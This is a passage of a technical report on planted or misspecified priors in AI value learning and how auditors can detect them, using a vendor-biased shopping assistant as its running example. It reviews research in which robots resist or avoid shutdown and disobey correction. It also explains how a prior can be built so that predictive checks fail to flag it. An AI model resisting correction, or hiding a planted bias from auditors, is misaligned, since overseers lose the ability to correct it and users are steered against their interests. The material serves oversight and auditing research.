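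A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument fails if the robot is certain of U and thinks the person might make a mistake, because the person's decision could only do harm. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

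For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting is best when Δ is positive. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second is the loss from random corrections.

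A narrow planted prior can therefore change whether the robot waits. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 6 on average, and that the person would wrongly veto an action worth 6 about 12% of the time. If the robot's estimate has a spread of 10, Δ is about 1.3 and the robot waits, but if a planted prior narrows the spread to 1, Δ falls to about −0.7 and the robot bypasses the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, but they left the study of wrong models to future work.

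Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied robots with wrong models using a series of small games. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In the first game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, so that the robot values the bad outcome at +54. In the 5% of cases with both the error and the bad outcome, the robot takes the risky action whatever the person says. These cases contribute −2.5 to the game's expected value, which outweighs the gains from the other cases.

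Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, it does, and the expected value is negative again. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a robot without the fault shuts down and accomplishes nothing. With a reward equal to what the robot would have gained by continuing, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse or better off.

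Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures. For example, suppose the reward function is correct but a planted prior assigns zero probability to the bad outcome. The robot then values the risky action at 2 and takes it regardless of instructions. A conflict check would flag the prior as soon as the person ordered the safe action, because under that prior the order had a probability below 0.5%. But the robot in Carey's games has no such check and no rule for responding to a conflict.

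Milli and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind. The robot follows orders for a fixed period, tests how well its model predicts them, and obeys permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores orders to shut down after the test.

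#### Replies to Carey

One reply is that Carey's robots are badly designed, so their behaviour isn't evidence against making a system uncertain about its reward. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly summarises the result as showing that a system may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is "not appropriately specified". Carey anticipated this reply and argued that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. The reply is even weaker when the prior is planted, because the planter has deliberately misspecified the uncertainty.

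Later work also suggests that uncertainty isn't enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, but does not claim that uncertainty is sufficient. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI system might not value learning or, even if it does, might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

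Avoiding shutdown doesn't prove that a system has a bad prior. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that people know everything the system knows. Without that assumption, a system assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown even when both play optimally. When a system overrides a person, the cause may be a planted prior or private information, and the system could cite private information in either case.

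Carey proposed a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. The rest of the system would also need a slight incentive to preserve the module. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

### Automatic rejection or a report to people

Automatic rejection is fast enough for thousands of product categories and doesn't require anyone to read a report. It can protect users from the vendor's prior if a neutral party chose the tails and weights before the data arrived. But if the vendor chose them, the learner can end up discounting the users' data and keeping the prior.

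Reporting a conflict works only if the recipients are independent of the planter, know enough to judge the conflict and have the power to act. A report to the vendor's own staff might only alert the planter that a check had caught the prior. Recipients could also miss reports of planted priors among false alarms caused by honest ones.

The recipients' answers also have to distinguish between the possible explanations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is the best choice under two different goals, observing that action can't make a system certain which goal is the true one, even if the person is perfectly rational. If the assistant recommends a house-brand soap that is also the cheapest, a user's approval does little to resolve the conflict. Asking the user to choose between a house-brand soap and a cheaper rival would be more informative.

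Drug regulation combines automatic protection with reporting. In the United States, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) is draft guidance for companies that want to use Bayesian methods to show that a drug works. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies would have to justify their priors, fix them in advance, and include unfavourable studies in their search for relevant data. The draft also recommends mixture priors and similar methods to protect against conflict. Penn's software can assemble the prior, the conflict checks and the results under alternative priors into one document for the regulator.

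The draft guidance also asks companies to state a prior's influence as an effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry the same information. For the assistant, the vendor's prior counts as much as 100 users' choices. An outside auditor seeing that figure for a category with only three real choices would have good reason to ask where the prior came from, even though it passed the conflict check.

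## When behaviour cannot reveal that the prior is wrong

A shopping assistant with a planted prior can predict perfectly what users do while inferring the opposite of their actual preferences. An auditor who can't see the prior therefore can't rule out a planted one by checking whether the assistant's predictions are accurate.

### Testing a model by its predictions

The usual form of this test is the posterior predictive check. Like Box's check, it compares the real data with simulated data, but the programmer draws the premiums from the fitted posterior instead of the prior. The simulated data follow

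p(new data | data) = ∫ P(new data | m) P(m | data) dm

The analyst chooses a diagnostic, which is a number that summarises a dataset, such as the count of house-brand picks. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose diagnostic is at least as large as the real dataset's.

The posterior predictive check is lenient because it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to judge it. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an extreme case. An analyst assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and uses their average as the diagnostic. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the observed average, so the simulated averages fall evenly on both sides of it and the p-value approaches 0.5. This happens even when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose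 averages do not converge, because the check tests only whether the fitted mean is close to the observed average, and it is close in both cases.

A different diagnostic, such as the largest measurement, would reveal the problem. Two published methods rescale the p-values so that they spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is right. Moran and colleagues show that neither helps in this example, because the rescaled values also spread evenly when the model is wrong.

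The remedy is to fit the model to part of the data and test its predictions on the rest. Moran and colleagues prove that in large samples this held-out check gives false alarms at the stated rate, provided the diagnostic is roughly normally distributed. In one of their simulations, a regression had 50 observations and 100 coefficients, and a very vague prior let it fit the noise. The held-out check rejected this model, but the posterior predictive check and both rescaled versions accepted it.

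Held-out checks can also miss errors. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) proves that a single split may miss a mild error however much data the analyst has. For instance, if a model assumes more noise than there is, a check on the average may almost never detect the error. The paper's alternative combines checks on several portions of the data, and its chance of catching an error approaches 100% as the data grow.

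A planted prior poses a further difficulty. The table gives original calculations for the assistant's prior, which is centred on 6 with a spread of 1, when users' choices split evenly. The held-out check fits the model to half the choices and tests it on the other half.

| Number of choices | p-value from the prior's predictions | Posterior predictive p-value | Held-out p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
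| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

After 10,000 choices, both checks on the right pass. They test the posterior, which by then hardly depends on the prior, so the assistant predicts well and these checks miss the planted prior. Only Box's check flags it, and it requires access to the prior.

A system can also generate realistic data when its stated prior is wrong. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) studies models that explain data through hidden variables. Developers often fit such a model with a simple prior, then estimate how the hidden variables are distributed and generate new data from that estimate instead. In a simulation, the hidden variables formed two clusters, but the prior assumed a single bell curve. Data generated from the prior failed a check against held-out data, while data generated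 from the estimate passed. This suits a developer who wants realistic samples, but an auditor who tested only those samples would have no reason to suspect the prior.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

In these examples, the planted prior made the assistant's early predictions worse, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a wrong belief about values need not affect predictions at all. They consider the best case for the learner, in which it already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The learner must then split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. A planner is the most general kind of human model, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

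For every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible (their Theorem 1). The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π for every reward function is compatible with all of them. If users always buy the cheapest soap, for example, the vendor can maintain that they most want the house brand, and that people buy the cheapest soap whatever they want.

Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, and a learner that acts on the wrong one can do much worse than it could have. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that, whatever the learner does, its shortfall from the best possible result will be at least half the largest possible shortfall under at least one reward function it can't rule out.

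The standard response to this kind of result is Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are very simple.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives out π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
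| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they like least |

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate π. These three contain little else, so they are close to the shortest programs possible. The planner in a realistic pair must also encode many detailed facts about people's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

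A fourth pair is more troubling because it isn't obviously absurd. It reverses both parts of the realistic pair (p, R) to give (−p, −R). The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The new pair therefore produces the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length, but every value has the opposite sign.

#### Objections to the simplicity argument

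Program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is enormously long, but they would need to know the true pair already, and someone planting a prior could use the same freedom to favour a false one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that length depends on the language and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

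Another objection is that the realistic pair might be the shortest program for the behaviour. If people's actions come from values filtered through biases, the best way to compress the actions might be to write down both the values and the biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this only informally and call their claim a conjecture. Similar arguments would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, yet physicists routinely separate them.

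This objection has some force against the three absurd pairs but very little against the reversed one. Even if the realistic pair is the shortest, the reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer, and where those go is a matter of convention. An engineer who works with costs instead of rewards would describe a sensible person as someone who minimises a number, and the same code describes a perverse person who minimises reward.

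The most practical reply is that a learner can use assumptions as well as behaviour. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine. Their theorems don't rule out a learner that starts by assuming people are roughly rational and adjusts from there. But somebody has to choose the assumptions, and in the shopping example the vendor chooses them.

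### Reversing a preference with a minus sign

A single number is enough to reproduce the reversed pair. Suppose users choose between the vendor's product and an equivalent rival at the same price, and pick the vendor's 30% of the time. The assistant's human model is

P(vendor's product) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

where θ is how much more users value the vendor's product than the rival, and β is how closely their choices follow their values. A probability of 0.3 requires βθ = ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. If β is 1, then θ is −0.85 and users prefer the rival. If β is −1, then θ is +0.85, and users prefer the vendor's product but tend to choose whichever they like less.

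The likelihood depends only on βθ, so the two explanations fit any set of these choices equally well. Suppose the vendor fixes β at −1 and centres the prior for θ on +0.85. Before seeing any data, the assistant correctly predicts that users will pick the house brand 30% of the time, so the conflict check passes. It makes the same prediction for the next thousand users, so the held-out check passes too. More data only shrink the standard error of θ, from about 0.22 after 100 choices to about 0.02 after 10,000, and the assistant keeps recommending a product that users avoid.

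An auditor who read β = −1 in a settings file would object at once. But someone planting this assumption could make it sound more reasonable, for instance by claiming that snobbery makes shoppers reject the products that suit them best. Such a claim can sound plausible because people do sometimes choose against their own interests.

Letting the assistant estimate β doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it starts 99% sure that β is 1 and 1% sure that β is −1, with a planted prior for θ centred on 0.85 and a spread of 0.5. If the user chooses the house brand 30% of the time over many choices, the assistant becomes about 77% sure that β is −1, because these priors make a perverse user more probable than one who dislikes the house brand. The conflict check still works, with a p-value of about 0.007, because the assistant thought the user would probably choose the house brand more often than not.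 If the prior for θ were centred on 0, the assistant would stay 99% sure that β is 1 however many choices it saw, because the choices would carry no information about the sign of β.

#### The part of a prior that data cannot update

Econometricians have studied this problem in general terms. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) follows Giacomini and Kitagawa in splitting a prior into two factors:

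P(structure) = P(distribution of the data) × P(structure | distribution of the data)

Observations update the assistant's belief about how often users pick the house brand, but they never change how it divides βθ into β and θ. Fixing β at −1 puts all of the prior's bias into that division, so checks on the data cannot detect it.

The assistant's 77% shows how a prior can appear to get around this limit. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that data can inform a quantity they don't identify if the prior links it to a quantity they do identify. In the example, the assistant could learn something about β from the choices only because of the planted prior for θ. An auditor who saw a sharp posterior for β might wrongly assume that users' behaviour alone had determined it.

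*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the alternative of using many priors over the values that the data can't tell apart. This is sensitivity analysis applied to the second factor. For choice data, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) goes further by putting a prior only on the choice probabilities and reporting the whole set of underlying values that fit. If β may be 1 or −1, the assistant would report that θ is about −0.85 or +0.85, and the auditor would see that its sign is undetermined. An empty set means that the model is wrong. For example, if the vendor insisted that β is 1 and that θ can't be negative, no value would fit a share of 30%.

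### Which mistakes in the human model are harmless

Some errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly which errors the three standard models tolerate. The optimality model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir used, assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take better actions. The causal entropy model assumes that people give up some reward to keep their actions random, where α is the weight they place on randomness.

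Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner with unlimited data would infer a good enough reward function. Their weaker standard requires the inferred function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

| Human model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
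|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the model can't recover the ranking even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people still take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong value of β, if it is positive |
| Causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong value of α, if it is positive |

Under the Boltzmann model, a vendor who set β to 3 instead of 1 would thus change the estimated strength of users' preferences but not their direction. A β of −1 falls outside both guarantees. So does the tilted layout assumption from earlier, because it implies that users with a mild preference for the house brand will usually pick the rival.

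None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much people mark down later rewards, or to a wrong account of what their actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct values, although they had expected in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically, and they call a distance of 0.5 very large. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, no bound below 0.5 on the error holds for every reward function, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of errors about what actions lead to.

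Suppose people value a reward tomorrow at 95% of the same reward today, but the learner assumes 94%. The inferred reward function could include a bonus of 100,000 for opening the vendor's app and a penalty of 100,000/0.94 the next day. At the assumed 94%, the two cancel, so adding them changes none of the learner's predictions, and no behaviour counts as evidence for or against them. At the true 95%, they add up to a loss of about 1,064 each time somebody opens the app, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

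Another of their theorems shows that, for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to the maximum of 1. The assistant example shows part of the reason. If users pick the house brand 50.5% of the time, θ is +0.02, and if they pick it 49.5% of the time, θ is −0.02. The distance ignores how strong preferences are, so these two estimates count as complete opposites.

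These are worst cases. A vendor gains little by reversing a preference that weak, and a learner with a sensible prior would give very low probability to a bonus of 100,000 for opening an app. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the failures, as long as the true one is not excluded. But under a planted prior, the reward function that the learner rates most probable may be the one that serves the planter. The theorems then imply that even a small error in the human model may be enough to keep behaviour from contradicting the planted prior.

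### When the learner's actions create the evidence

A learner that acts as well as observes can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products.

The shopping assistant could do this without any intent to manipulate. Suppose users don't care which brand they buy, but appearing first on the screen is worth 6 points to any product. Because of its planted prior, the assistant lists the house brand first, and 77% of users pick it. If its human model doesn't account for screen position, the assistant infers a premium of 6 points for the house brand. The prior now matches the data exactly, and the next group of users will choose as predicted.

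In Armstrong's more extreme example, from *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a person who has never taken heroin says no to it, but would say yes after somebody gave them some. A system that assumes people know and report their own values must find one reward function that explains both answers. Under one such function, the person wants to avoid heroin unless somebody has forced it on them, in which case they want it badly.

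In a formal version of the example, the system starts more than 90% sure that heroin is bad for the person and leaves them alone. It then learns how people react in both situations, and only the compound reward function fits those reactions. That function gives 2 points if the system forces heroin on the person and 1 point if it doesn't, so the system forces it. Knowing how people would react is enough for the system to reach this decision without trying it first. Its predictions are correct, but what it learned makes its decision worse.

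Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an improbable reward function can make such interference look worthwhile. Let ε be the probability that the learner gives to a convenient reward function, one that it could satisfy very well by first changing how the person behaves. The learner interferes if

ε × (value under the convenient function) + (1 − ε) × (value under the real one) > value of leaving the person alone

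Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10, and interfering is worth 9 under the real reward function but 200 under the convenient one. With ε at 1%, interfering has an expected value of about 10.9, which is higher than the value of leaving the person alone. Someone planting a prior would therefore only have to give the convenient reward function a small probability.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the best policy in an assistance game, the kind of setup Carey studied, would never rig its own learning. The system has a single prior over a fixed reward function, and the rules of probability prevent it from expecting its beliefs to move in a direction it chooses. Armstrong replied that the system in the heroin example updates correctly and then maximises a compound reward function, and that the result looks the same as rigging. They disagreed less than it seemed,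 because Shah's objection was only about rigging and Shah accepted that a bad prior or a bad rule for updating it would still cause trouble.

Forbidding the system to influence people at all would be too strict. Armstrong imagines a system that persuades someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries to try them a few times, and the person comes to love them. As with heroin, the person refuses beforehand and is enthusiastic afterwards. Telling the cases apart requires what Armstrong calls bridging assumptions, rules about which behaviour counts as evidence of what people value. Ordering the same Sichuan hot pot every week is good evidence that a diner likes it, but not if the diner owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

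### Evidence that would expose the assumption

An experiment can settle whether screen position explains the effect. If the assistant lists the rival first for a random half of users, and the house brand's share falls from 77% to 23% in that half, position explains the whole effect and the premium is 0. The same approach works for the tilted layout assumption, provided the auditor can test a layout both sides accept as neutral. The auditor should control the randomisation, rather than the vendor.

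Changing the layout doesn't help with β = −1, because the assistant would misread the new choices in the same way. To test β, the auditor needs choices where the better option is already known. For example, the assistant could offer users the same bottle of soap at two prices. If 90% take the cheaper one, β must be positive, and the 30% share for the house brand then means users prefer the rival. This relies on the modest normative assumption that people would rather pay less for the same thing, which the vendor would find hard to dispute.

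Watching users in more situations may not reveal that the prior is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work showing that data from several environments can narrow the range of possible reward functions when the human model is right. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that uncertainty about people's irrationality can persist however many tasks the learner observes, because the reversed pair fits the behaviour in all of them.

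Comparing users' choices with their statements would also expose the conflict, if users say they prefer the rival and the assistant takes those statements at face value. To prevent this, the planter would have to add an assumption that users also say the opposite of what they mean, and each added assumption gives the auditor another one to find and question.

Seeing how people reach their decisions would also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Alice might call Bob's bet because she wants the money and judges from the cards that he will probably lose. Or she might be in love with Bob, infer from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and want him to win. The action is the same in both cases, but the reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an examiner could read the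 code and see which calculation it runs, provided the variable names mean what they seem to mean. Nobody can read a shopper's mind this way, but an auditor with access to the assistant's code can read what the assistant assumes about shoppers.

Someone planting the prior carefully could still limit the damage from the soap test by setting β to −1 only for choices that involve the house brand. Users' choice of the cheaper bottle would then show that they choose sensibly when buying every other product, and the vendor would have to explain why they stop doing so when its own brand is an option.

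## Experiments on inferring rewards under wrong assumptions

Researchers have often given a learner a false assumption and measured how far its inferred rewards went wrong. The assumption usually stood in for an honest mistake and was often badly wrong. The experiments used small simulated worlds or a single robot arm. Someone planting a prior would instead choose an assumption that fits what people do. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how an error spreads than about how often a check would catch a planted prior.

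### How much an error in the human model matters

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of human behavior leads to nearly correct inferred rewards. They measured the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between people's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts from their true reward function.

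The first tests used three small grids, with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava traps. Moves failed to go in the intended direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated that risk or cared too little about later rewards, and the learner's model of people included neither bias. In all three grids, a small error in that model led to only a small error in the inferred value of the goal.

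The team then used Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and had the learner infer the landing pad's position from how the pilot flew. The results were similar when simulated pilots misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. Ten people also played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to one side. The team trained a model to imitate these players and mixed it into the learner's human model in growing proportions. The closer the human model came to the real players, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

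A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which this has to happen:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the error in the human model, and c measures how sharply each action's probability changes with the reward. The condition is roughly that once an action becomes less likely as a reward increases, further increases never make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also assume that the data determine a single reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

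The bound gives little protection against the vendor's tilted layout assumption. By this report's own calculation, D is about 0.17 in that case, so the bound allows an error of up to 6.9 points, and the actual error is 6. An auditor can't measure D from ordinary choices either, because D depends on what people would do given their true premium, which is unknown.

Another, more worrying theorem of theirs applies to continuous actions, such as the force on a joystick. For any human model and any dataset, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. This hypothetical person strongly prefers actions within tiny ranges around those in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and their experiments support this view.

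However, a planter could reverse the construction by writing a human model that has these spikes only under the reward function the planter favours. The planter would have to know the actions in advance, so a record of the human model dated before the data would rule this out. The trick also fails for the shopping assistant, because a narrow spike isn't possible when the choice is between only two products.

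### Wrong beliefs about a person's options

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging was all they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

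They tested five types of this error in four simulated grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred their reward function from a wrong list of available routes. They drew 24 random pairs of lists for each type. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who had the best route | Average regret |
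|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Both | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person lacked | Both | −0.04 |
| Does both | Both | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person lacked | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Does both | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In such cases, the person picked the better of two bad routes, but that route was the worst one on the robot's list. The robot therefore concluded the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

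A fifth grid used a more natural mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal", but the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected the best route, and its regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options the person might have had, because that makes the worst kind of error less likely. This advice depends on the person having had at least two options. If the vendor's page hides the cheaper rival, as in the earlier example, every buyer has only one option and so chooses the worst item on the assistant's list.

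Some of these errors are easy to notice. If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot's list of possible actions is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say the robot should fall back on a safe default. They left such cases out of their experiments. This check will never catch a vendor that overstates what users could see, since every real purchase is on the list. To catch that, an auditor would need a log of what the page displayed.

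### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Most value learners ask which of their hypotheses is best without asking whether any of them is good. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot ask both questions. Their human model is the exponential one described earlier, applied to movements of the robot's arm. In it, θ says how much the person cares about each feature, such as distance from a laptop, and β again says how closely the person's behaviour follows those concerns. Designers usually fix β. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it, as follows:

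1. The robot lists 19 settings of θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally probable at first. Every θ has the same length, because doubling θ and halving β would otherwise change nothing.
2. It compares the person's demonstration with 1,500 alternative movements and updates the probability of each pair of θ and β.
3. If the most probable β is low for every θ, no hypothesis explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

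Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When they tried to avoid a laptop, which was among the robot's features, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right θ with a high β. But β was low for every θ when they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not one of the features.

The method failed when the two aims overlapped. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. The overlap was accidental, but this test is the closest of these to a planted prior, because someone planting a prior would look for a false explanation that fits the observed behavior. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop did expose the error.

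#### Learning from a push

For corrections made while the arm was moving, the team needed a faster method. The robot worked out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features as much as the person's actual push u did, then estimated

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people are assumed to mind the effort. A wasteful push suggests that the person was after something the robot doesn't represent. The robot then scaled down its learning according to the probability that the push had such an aim, which it judged from pushes that 12 other people had made with known aims.

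In the main study, 12 participants corrected this robot and an ordinary one with a fixed β. The new method had significantly lower regret when the robots lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), with no detectable difference when they had it (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them. It ignored corrections it couldn't explain, which is safer than misreading them but still doesn't do what people asked.

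#### Blaming people instead of the prior

Ignoring unexplained evidence can do harm when the prior is planted, because a robot that learns nothing from people keeps its prior. Suppose that instead of fixing users' sensitivity to the premium at 0.2, the shopping assistant estimates it, treating all values from 0 to 0.4 as equally probable at the start. In an original calculation, the estimated premium after 100 evenly split choices at equal prices is about 5.8 points, compared with 3 when the sensitivity was fixed. The estimate stays near the vendor's figure because the assistant infers a sensitivity of about 0.03, which means that users choose almost at random.

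An auditor can check that low sensitivity against how users behave elsewhere. If they respond strongly to price differences there, they are not choosing at random, and the prior is more likely to be the problem. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't tell whether the robot is missing hypotheses or has a wrong model of the human. They also warn that a robot with a very flexible set of hypotheses can explain almost any single demonstration, so it needs many varied demonstrations to discover that it is wrong.

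### Detecting a wrong model from a person's orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the source of the rule that Carey later criticised, describes an earlier method that uses a person's orders to detect whether a robot is missing features. In the paper's simulations, a person who sometimes makes mistakes orders one of ten actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to obey. The value of an action depends on ten features. A robot with the right features eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to overrule the mistakes. A robot with missing features can do worse, because it overrules good orders too.

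The check relies on maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the orders most probable and uses no prior. After a single order, a robot that estimates rewards this way will agree with the order if any reward function it can represent would make that action the best one. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders, estimates a reward function from each order separately, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it would have disagreed with more than a small share of the orders, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying.

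In the simulations, this robot earned more than one without the check when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

Milli and colleagues also proved that a robot may refuse a sensible first order if someone gives it an "adversarial" prior that outweighs the order. Their check would not detect such a prior, because it is computed without the prior. If a user tells the shopping assistant to pick the rival at equal prices, a negative premium explains the order, so the check passes. But an assistant with the vendor's prior still estimates a premium of about 5.8 points and would choose the house brand. Its most probable premium would fall to zero only after about 60 such orders in a row.

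An auditor could use the gap between the two estimates as a test. They could run the assistant with and without its prior on the same orders and count the orders that only the version with the prior disobeys. Milli and colleagues didn't try this. It would be a form of sensitivity analysis, with the same limits.

Work on disobedient robots has continued, including the benchmark in *When Robots Say No* (2025). Other researchers have applied Bayesian reward inference to language models. Cai, Yuan and colleagues used it to train the models in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, and a later team used it for auditing.

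### Auditing a language model's objectives

In *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), the learner infers what a language model is trying to achieve and reports how uncertain it is. The team started with six small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and trained a copy of each to avoid toxic language. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so the researchers knew the true objective. The audit had three stages:

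1. The original and the trained copy each continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens. The auditor treated the trained copy's text as the preferred one and inferred a reward function under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward was a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal states, and the prior for every weight was a bell curve centred on zero.
2. The auditor divided the data into five rounds, used each posterior as the next round's prior, and tracked how much uncertainty remained.
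3. The team trained the original model again, this time on the inferred reward, and compared the result with training on the true one.

For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, uncertainty fell in every round while accuracy rose. When trained on the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from rounds two to five produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as the true reward did, which is good evidence that the auditor had recovered a usable version of the objective. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version of the paper that the method also worked for preferences about helpfulness.

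The uncertainty measures are less useful for finding a planted prior. Bou and colleagues say that a posterior which widens between rounds may be a sign of conflict or of a wrong model. In their own setup, however, it can't widen once the fitting is complete. For each weight, the best-fitting bell curve satisfies

1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + (a term from the data that is never negative)

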